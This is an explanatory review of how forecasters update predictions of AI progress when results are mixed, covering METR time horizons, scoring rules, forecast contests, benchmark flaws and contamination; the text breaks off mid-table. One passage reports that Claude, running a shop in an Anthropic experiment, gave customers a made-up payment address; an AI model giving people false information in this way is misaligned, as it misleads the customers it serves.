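# Updating forecasts of AI progress when systems beat expectations on some tasks and fail on others as predicted

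## What AI forecasts predict and how results can diverge from them

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and when, usually with probabilities. Researchers, professional forecasters and public prediction platforms publish such estimates. Many cover the next year or two, so they can soon be compared with results. Often, systems do better than forecast on some tasks and fail on others as expected. Forecasters then have to decide how much to revise their estimates, and in which direction.

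Most of these forecasts concern large language models, especially frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Companies build them in stages. In pretraining, a neural network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for each word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the network's internal weights to make the missing word more probable. Companies repeat this procedure, described in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, over web pages, books, video transcripts and any other text they can get. Later training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score (the reward), and the training program strengthens behaviour that scored well. For work that takes many steps, developers add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its interaction with them, so a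 test score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

### Benchmarks, tasks and milestones

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and forecasts are easiest to grade when they name a benchmark, a score and a date. Such forecasts soon stop being useful, because models approach full marks and "saturate" the benchmark, and scores on its harder replacement do not continue the earlier trend. It is also hard to predict progress on one benchmark from scores on another. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated those of 2015, but could not have anticipated that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

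Other forecasts name a concrete task, such as whether an AI system will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (a short list of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 survey, one quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter gave it only 30%. Language models largely drafted this review, published by the research organisation RAND, and its human authors checked it. Forecasts of this kind leave less room for dispute when the date comes, but a yes-or-no result doesn't show how close a failed attempt came.

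The forecasts that attract the most attention give arrival dates for broad milestones, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues take to mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. These dates depend heavily on how the milestone is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the "full automation of labor", which sounds nearly the same, was 2116. People may also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be correct, because the researcher is predicting when a capable system will exist and the economist is predicting when it will have changed the economy.

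Nobody can grade a milestone forecast until the milestone arrives or the date passes. Until then, forecasters rely on the other two kinds of forecast, treating benchmark scores and completed tasks as indirect evidence about the milestone. Most of the difficulty in updating comes from deciding what that evidence implies about the milestone.

### The time horizon

Much of the recent argument relies on the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a way around benchmark saturation. The measure puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by recording how long each takes a skilled person.

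METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for measuring time horizons. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task, and averages the times of those who succeed to get the task's length. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives those probabilities.

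Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of the tasks that take a person half an hour, on 50% of those that take two hours, and on 20% of those that take eight. Its 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% time horizon is thirty minutes. The curve behind these numbers has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^b}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *H* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. In the example *b* is 1, so each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. A larger *b* would bring the two closer together.

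A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the system can work unattended. The system is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance of success is about even across two-hour tasks as a group, but varies from task to task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, so an experienced employee would need less than two hours for a task that METR rates at two hours.

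Kwa, West and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the last estimate was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

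Critics object to the 50% success threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that a graph of half-successes does not measure reliability, which he regards as these systems' main weakness. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects higher reliability levels to follow the same path. This addresses how fast horizons grow, but Marcus's point about the level of reliability still holds, because the horizon for a user who needs the job done nine times in ten is much shorter than the headline number.

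### Expected and unexpected results

Someone forecasting a quantity such as the time horizon has, or should have, a forecast distribution, which assigns probabilities to the whole range of possible values. The forecaster considers the result as likely to be above the median as below it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, for instance, METR's Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. A result of 25 hours would hardly surprise someone with that distribution, but one of 100 hours would.

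A forecaster's stated probabilities can be trusted if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the events given an 80% chance happen. Checking this takes many resolved questions. Sarma and colleagues note that the forecasting platform Metaculus has been well calibrated on its resolved questions, but nobody has a track record of forecasting the arrival of AGI.

For a single task that a system either does or fails to do, there are four possible outcomes.

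| | Forecaster thought success likely | Forecaster thought success unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| System succeeds | Expected success | Unexpected success |
| System fails | Unexpected failure | Expected failure |

The difference between the columns is one of degree, since a failure is barely surprising after a forecast of 55% success but very surprising after a forecast of 97%.

METR published two results in November 2026 that belong near the right-hand side of the table. The first was a study of AI research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR's team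 had not expected substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The comparison is loose because scores can grow faster for several reasons, but the result was well above these expectations.

Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new time-horizon measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially while models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. The computer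 scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. But he said so after the result, and this failure would count as expected in the strict sense only if someone had stated a probability for it beforehand.

If every result had beaten the forecast, the correction would be fairly simple. The forecaster would assume faster progress and move all the dates closer. If every result had fallen short, the forecaster would do the reverse. No single adjustment works for mixed results. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five coding tasks a 30% chance of success by the end of the year and each of five judgment tasks a 10% chance, for an expected total of two successes. At the end of the year, all five coding tasks have succeeded and none of the judgment tasks have.

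The forecaster expected two successes and got five because the coding forecasts were far too cautious. If the judgment tasks are independent and each had a 10% chance of success, there was a 59% chance that all five would fail. Those failures give no reason to change the judgment forecasts, and raising all ten probabilities to match the total would discard a forecast that had just done well.

Several explanations fit the past year's ten results but lead to different forecasts for the next year. Perhaps all abilities are improving faster than forecast, and the judgment tasks had further to go. Perhaps the developers found a training method that works on code and little else. Or the coding tasks may have been easier for machines than they looked, in which case the successes are weaker evidence of fast progress than they seem. Fewer of these explanations would fit if the results had been uniform.

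Professional analysts also disagree about the evidence. Mowshowitz takes METR's Anthropic study as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, full self-improvement by AI systems may be less than a year away. In the same month, Naam used OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research work falls far short of what benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing.

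### Jaggedness

AI systems performed unevenly long before language models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces this observation to Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that AI systems could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic. High-level reasoning took relatively little computation, while low-level perception took a great deal. People tend to assume the opposite because they see without effort but have to work at algebra.

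The current word, "jagged", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. As Morris and colleagues summarise it, the line between tasks that AI could and could not automate did not follow how difficult people perceived the tasks to be. Helen Toner explains in a 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that among tasks that seem about equally hard to people, some fall well inside what AI systems can do, some sit on the border and some lie outside it.

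Each of her examples pairs a success with a failure. Models from 2024 scored around 50% on a benchmark of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude ran a small shop, where it chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. It also turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15 and gave customers a made-up address for payments. These models are old and newer ones may well not fail in the same ways, but the examples still matter to forecasters because the successes gave no sign of the failures.

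Jaggedness in this sense is relative to people. Morris and colleagues, who also propose an index for it, count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, even if it is much better or worse than people at every task. Jaggedness also differs from surprise, which is relative to a forecast. A forecaster who knew exactly where a system was strong and weak would not be surprised by its results, even if they were very jagged.

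How hard a task is for people can be a misleading guide to how hard it is for a language model, because human difficulty reflects how people acquire skills. Someone who can do hard mathematics has almost certainly learned easy mathematics along the way, so in people one skill predicts related ones. A language model may not have learned this way. The Yale Review's essay points out that exams written for humans assume a candidate who has not memorised large portions of the internet. It also describes tests in which Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody picked were rather small. The detail would not affect a careful schoolchild's answer, but every model tested did substantially worse.

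Reinforcement learning widens the gap between the two scales. It works best where a program can easily check the answer, which Toner says is why AI has advanced so fast in mathematics and code. It is hard to write a reward for planning a child's summer around several camps, their dates and where the child's friends are going, even though the task is not intellectually demanding. Some work also depends on information that nobody can paste into a model, such as which colleague to call when the official guidance is out of date.

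Even within software, the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The differences across fields are larger still. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at different absolute levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

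A forecaster with mixed results therefore cannot judge how far AI has advanced just by ranking the tasks by how hard they seem. They have to decide whether and how far to revise the forecast when some results were surprising and the rest were as predicted. They also have to decide whether the pattern of successes and failures is evidence about what is driving progress, and so about which tasks AI systems will master next. If they change their mind about either, they then have to decide how many months or years to move the forecast dates.

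## Recording forecasts and scoring them against results

Whether a result counts as a surprise depends on what the forecaster committed to beforehand. To score a forecast, a grader needs to know the task, the performance that counts as success, the deadline, the probability, and the resolution rule (the rule for deciding what happened).

The resolution rule is usually the longest part of a recorded forecast. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, began a forecasting contest whose questions included the best score any AI system would reach on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 30 June of each year. Under the rule in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, a model could use scratch space and train on anything except the test set. Its developers did not have to release it, but they had to report the score in a published paper or through an official company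 channel. Steinhardt would decide ambiguous cases himself.

Small details of the rule for settling a question can decide the outcome. On 30 June 2022, the last day that counted, a model called Minerva raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50.3%, against a forecast of 12.7%. Had the announcement come a day later, the record would have stayed at about 7%, and graders would have recorded that forecasters expected too much of AI that year. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs, about 15 points above the best score without them. Readers of Steinhardt's results disagreed about whether such a score would count. One argued that a program can try a thousand possible answers, which defeats the purpose of many of the problems, and pointed to a ban on calculators stated in a comment under the question on Metaculus. Another could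 find no such ban in the question itself.

Many published predictions leave out the probability. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and grades them the following year as hits, partial hits or misses. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Few commentators keep so open a record, but the 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities. It would show excellent calibration if the forecasters had thought each prediction about as likely as not, and severe overconfidence if they had been 90% sure of each.

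### Percentiles, Brier scores and logarithmic scores

If the forecast is a distribution over a quantity, the simplest way to grade it is to find the percentile at which the result fell. The actual MATH score in June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so he had considered a higher score somewhat more likely than a lower one. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's results spread evenly across the percentiles, with about a tenth above the 90th. If far more than a tenth land there, the forecasts are too low, and if results cluster at both ends, the distributions are too narrow. A vague forecaster can do well by this measure, because someone who spreads probability evenly from 0 to 100% on every benchmark will rarely see a result in the tails.

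For a yes-or-no question, the two standard scores are

$$\text{Brier}=(p-o)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log}=-\ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

where *p* is the probability of the event and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better for both. Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69 on every question.

Neither score gives a forecaster a reason to exaggerate. Suppose someone believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*. By their own lights, their expected Brier score is

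$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated probability, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The logarithmic score has the same property. The scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If something happens after one forecaster gave it 5% and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are close, at 0.90 and 0.98, while their logarithmic scores are 3.0 and 4.6. A forecaster who gave it 0% would get an infinite logarithmic score.

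If two forecasters expect a system to fail a task, one with 95% confidence and the other with 55%, a grader who records only hits and misses will give them the same score whether the system fails or succeeds.

| Forecast | Brier if it fails | Log if it fails | Brier if it succeeds | Log if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% failure | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 3.00 |
| 55% failure | 0.2025 | 0.60 | 0.3025 | 0.80 |

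Across twenty tasks, the first forecaster, who gives each a 95% chance of failure, expects one success, while the second, at 55%, expects nine. Their average Brier scores are 0.05 and 0.21 if one task succeeds, and 0.41 and 0.25 if nine do. The first forecaster scores better as long as fewer than five tasks succeed. Someone who gave a task a 55% chance of failure can claim little credit for predicting that failure, because 55% is close to even odds.

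An average score can also hide a mixed result. The forecaster in the previous section gave 30% to each of five coding tasks that succeeded and 10% to each of five judgment tasks that failed. Their Brier score is 0.49 on every coding task and 0.01 on every judgment task, for an average of 0.25. They would have got the same average by answering 50% every time, even though they were badly wrong on coding and nearly perfect on judgment. Scores for AI forecasts are more useful when the grader reports them by type of task.

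### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt's group ran its contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The contest covered four benchmarks, with deadlines in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Besides MATH, these were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional exams; Something Something v2, which tests video recognition; and a version of the CIFAR-10 image test that measures adversarial robustness, or how well a system still recognises pictures that someone has altered to make it fail.

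| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% |

In the first year, systems scored far above the forecasts on MATH and MMLU, which use exam-style questions, and both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Robustness was the only benchmark on which systems did worse than forecast. They fell a little short, and the result was towards the edge of the forecast distribution but still inside it.

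The contest's design may have made the surprise look larger. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could draw, and the average payout was about $20 per question. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose members could draw any distribution. The score that models reached on MATH in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

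Some forecasters did better in the second year. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These results were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts he had registered eleven months earlier. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The MATH result was within the range that Hypermind's forecasters predicted, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

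He also tried to grade a 2022 tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues had run with AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on other subjects. Participants had predicted scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks only for 2024 and 2030, so he used the latest Metaculus forecasts for 2024 in place of actual results. Results should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the experts, the chances were 15% and 30%. Because this method grades one forecast against another, its ranking of the two groups depends on Metaculus having been right about 2024.

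The experts did better than Steinhardt expected. A year earlier, he had thought that experts underestimated progress even more than the contest's forecasters did. He had based that view on hallway conversations, whereas the tournament's experts wrote down numbers and had a small sum of money at stake. He suspects that they did better partly because they put in more effort and partly because experts who agree to register forecasts are more likely to be right.

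Steinhardt had published his reasoning too, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He attributed about 8 of the 18 points he counted as MATH's gain to training the model on its own step-by-step solutions, 5 to a bigger model, 4 to a better balance between model size and data, and 2 to more data, then subtracted 1 for a smaller amount of specialised mathematics. He had foreseen most of these sources of improvement and roughly how large they would be, but had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data, and that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respect. He acknowledges that two questions are too few to show much about calibration, but publishing the reasons for a forecast lets a grader check more than the final number.

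### The 2025 AI Digest survey

In late 2024 AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later analysed the answers of the 421 people who took part, most of whom were early in their careers. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and this half scored about as well as the rest. Five of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research.

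| Benchmark | Best score at the time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

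The second figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath are from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1.

The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI doubted that faulty test items explained the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the Cybench forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend. A forecast of the best reported score must also account for what AI companies will choose to report, and other forecasters expected them to avoid publishing high scores, since these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

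The FrontierMath forecast looks less impressive given how people arrived at it. The median forecast was well below the eventual result before o3, and rose to somewhat above that result afterwards. The starting figure of 24% also came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI's tests, which decided the outcome, gave o3 at most 18.7%. Other outcomes were also uncertain. Graders first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, and the benchmark's maintainers had changed most of its tasks during the year. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the benchmark's seven problems.

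About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals. The result fell inside 87% of them for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, an average of 81%. That is close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration, but it is weaker evidence than hundreds of intervals would suggest, because everyone forecast the same five numbers. One unexpected model release could have made most of the intervals wrong together.

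Four other questions concerned the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its models under its 2023 safety framework. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, 65% that the model autonomy level would do so, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose, giving Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

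Most of that poor average comes from the question on chemical and biological risks, and its wording helps explain the miss. A model would reach the high level if it either enabled an expert to develop a novel threat or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that novel threats were a long way off, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the second condition was enough on its own, and forecasters had underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

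The largest miss was revenue. Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve), but the total was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of forecasters' 80% intervals contained that figure. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an old figure for OpenAI and so gave a starting value of $4.7 billion. The true value at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, so the right starting value would have raised their forecasts to at most $19 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

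These respondents were more bullish about AI than almost anyone, yet on average they got the benchmarks about right and underestimated revenue by half. Other sets of forecasts erred in different directions. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters and the public were the most cautious, experts also expected too little progress, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was slower than in their own scenario. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, covers an older and larger set of 111 questions, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters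 had expected too much progress. Assuming that forecasters always underestimate AI would have led to errors on several of these questions.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and had predicted $17 billion in revenue. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, with a deadline of 31 December. For quantities that already had a trend, her medians included the 24-hour time horizon and $110 billion in annualised revenue for the same three companies (20th percentile $60 billion, 80th percentile $300 billion).

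She also chose two tasks in each of five fields, an easier one she thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of completing by the deadline and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. If a task's outcome depended on how much computing an AI system could use, she capped spending on computing at roughly what a person would charge for the same job.

The time-horizon forecast was the first to look wrong. In her March post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, whereas her 80th percentile in January had been about 40. She also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it, in which case it might never be possible to score the forecast clearly. A grader should keep both forecasts, with their dates, because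 keeping only the March revision would hide the error in January's.

In August she graded all ten tasks, again on Planned Obsolescence.

| Field | 80% task | August grade | 20% task | August grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
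| Video | Coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Festival-like film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Game design | Two-hour visual novel of low commercial quality | Probably done | Excellent ten-hour text game or better visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

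Progress in mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's forecast. In 2025 AI models won gold at the Olympiad but failed its sixth problem, usually the hardest. In July 2026 several systems got full marks. AI systems had also settled more than a dozen open research questions, with proofs or counterexamples verified by formal proof-checking software. When Cotra suggested that her harder mathematics forecast had been beaten, several people replied that the systems could not explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves. She considered the forecast beaten in spirit, because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made it.

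Cotra concluded that no AI system had organised a wedding from start to finish, because there was money in doing so and she would have heard of the first one. She inferred this from the lack of reported successes rather than from watching a system try and fail. The inference is fairly persuasive for a wedding but less so for a child's party, where AI systems seemed able to handle every component but setting up an agent might be more trouble than the party was worth. Cotra used two language models, Fable and Sol, to help with the grading, and they gave different answers about the party. Fable's answer was that an AI system had probably organised one without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that this had probably not happened yet. Fable's completion of a Pokémon game in June was part of the evidence for another item, which is a reason to have someone else check the grades.

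The wording of a forecast can change over time. The January text on the Effective Altruism Forum compares the AI system with a top player of Slay the Spire 2. The version that Cotra quotes in August compares it with a top player who has had 50 hours of practice, which is an easier standard. The change could have decided a closer case, but it made no difference here, because agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

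#### Early grades and small samples

Grading forecasts in August when their deadline is in December biases the score, because a success is final as soon as it happens but an undone task cannot count as a failure until the year ends. Of Cotra's five easier tasks, three had succeeded by August and two were unresolved. Counting only the settled tasks gives a score of three out of three, while counting the unresolved ones as failures gives three out of five, even though months remained before the deadline.

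It is fairer to compare the results with what the January forecasts implied for August. For simplicity, this assumes that a task not yet done had the same chance of being done each week. An 80% chance by the end of December then implies a 62% chance by 13 August, and a 20% chance implies about 13%. Cotra should therefore have expected AI systems to have done about three of the easier tasks and 0.6 of the harder ones by then. They had done three of the easier ones, counting the visual novel, and either none or one of the harder ones, depending on whether the mathematics paper counts.

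By that count her forecasts were on schedule, but she estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Two things partly explain the difference. AI systems improve during the year, so more of the probability belongs in the later months, which would put three successes by August ahead of schedule. The count also ignores the margin of success, which was large in mathematics. Her estimate of the speed-up is still a judgment about those margins and can't be derived from the ten grades.

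The timing of a review also affects its result. Cotra reviewed her forecasts in March because the time-horizon forecast looked too low, and in August because a mathematics forecast seemed to have failed. Someone who reviews forecasts after every striking success, but not after a month without one, will report more evidence of fast progress than someone who reviews them on fixed dates.

Ten tasks are too few to judge calibration well. If five independent tasks each have exactly an 80% chance, all five succeed 33% of the time and three or fewer succeed 26% of the time, so neither result would be a sign of poor calibration. It takes well over a hundred independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 80% events happen 80% of the time from one whose 80% events happen 70% of the time. Cotra's tasks also aren't independent. She noted afterwards that most of the difficulty of a ten-minute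 film may lie in making a coherent four-minute scene, so the two video forecasts could easily prove wrong together. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and larger sets like the Metaculus tournament take years to build.

The last problem is that Cotra picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI systems. She raises this in a footnote, and a larger sample would not remove the problem. An Olympiad problem has a definite answer and a marking scheme, whereas much of the work of planning a wedding is finding out what the couple want and dealing with a caterer who changes the price.

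Cotra could have allowed for this when she set her probabilities, so it need not distort her calibration. It does distort any extrapolation from her list to work in general, because the tasks that are easiest to score are a sample of human work that favours AI. For that reason, and because people she respects had already told her that some of her January forecasts were too bullish, she did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme outcomes, such as the 10% she had given to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year. Forecasters could include more tasks that need a human judge, as Steinhardt did for his ambiguous cases, but this would lead to more disputes like the one over the mathematics paper.

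## Checking that a surprising result is real

A result can differ from a forecast because the forecaster misjudged the AI system or because the test mismeasured it. A system may pass without having the ability the test is meant to measure (a false success), or fail despite having it (a false failure). Either error can make a forecast look more or less accurate than it was.

### Faulty tasks and memorised answers

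The AI Digest respondents expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the result was 80.9%. Each of the benchmark's 500 problems comes from a real issue in an open-source Python project. The model gets the issue report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if its code satisfies hidden tests, some of which check the fix while others check that nothing else broke.

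OpenAI had selected these 500 problems in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) audits the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems.

In about 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. In about 26 others, the tests covered functions that the description left out. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests check that three bugs are fixed.

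If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Epoch AI had estimated the benchmark's error rate at only 5 to 10%, and some forecasters had assumed that scores would level off at around 90%. Their forecast of 88% was about 98% of their assumed maximum, and the actual score of 80.9% was about 97% of the maximum that the audit implies. On this reading, the forecasters judged the models' ability accurately, but their forecast was too high because they underestimated how many problems were flawed.

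However, models passed some of the flawed problems. Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the full set, about 17 problems more than the audit's count of sound ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems its reviewers considered almost impossible. It attributes such successes to contamination, meaning that the test material was in the model's training data. In one case the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information from the release notes, that the parameter had probably appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

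OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

Contamination makes the 80.9% score harder to interpret. If the leading model passed none of the flawed problems, it solved about 97% of the sound ones. If it passed 31 flawed problems, it solved about 89% of the sound ones, and it may have memorized the answers to some of those too. The shortfall from the forecast is therefore weak evidence that coding progress was slow, but the score doesn't show that progress was on schedule either. A near-perfect score from a later model wouldn't settle the question, because any score far above 84% must include passes on problems whose tests reject many correct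 solutions.

The audit was also more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lax, because OpenAI reviewed problems that o3 often failed. Tests that accept wrong solutions would mostly be among the 362 problems OpenAI didn't review.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. It later audited that benchmark as well and, according to the news site NeuronFeed, found serious flaws in about 30% of the 731 public tasks.

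### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for the same model, published on the same day in September 2026. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record of a long game so the model can keep using it.

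| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
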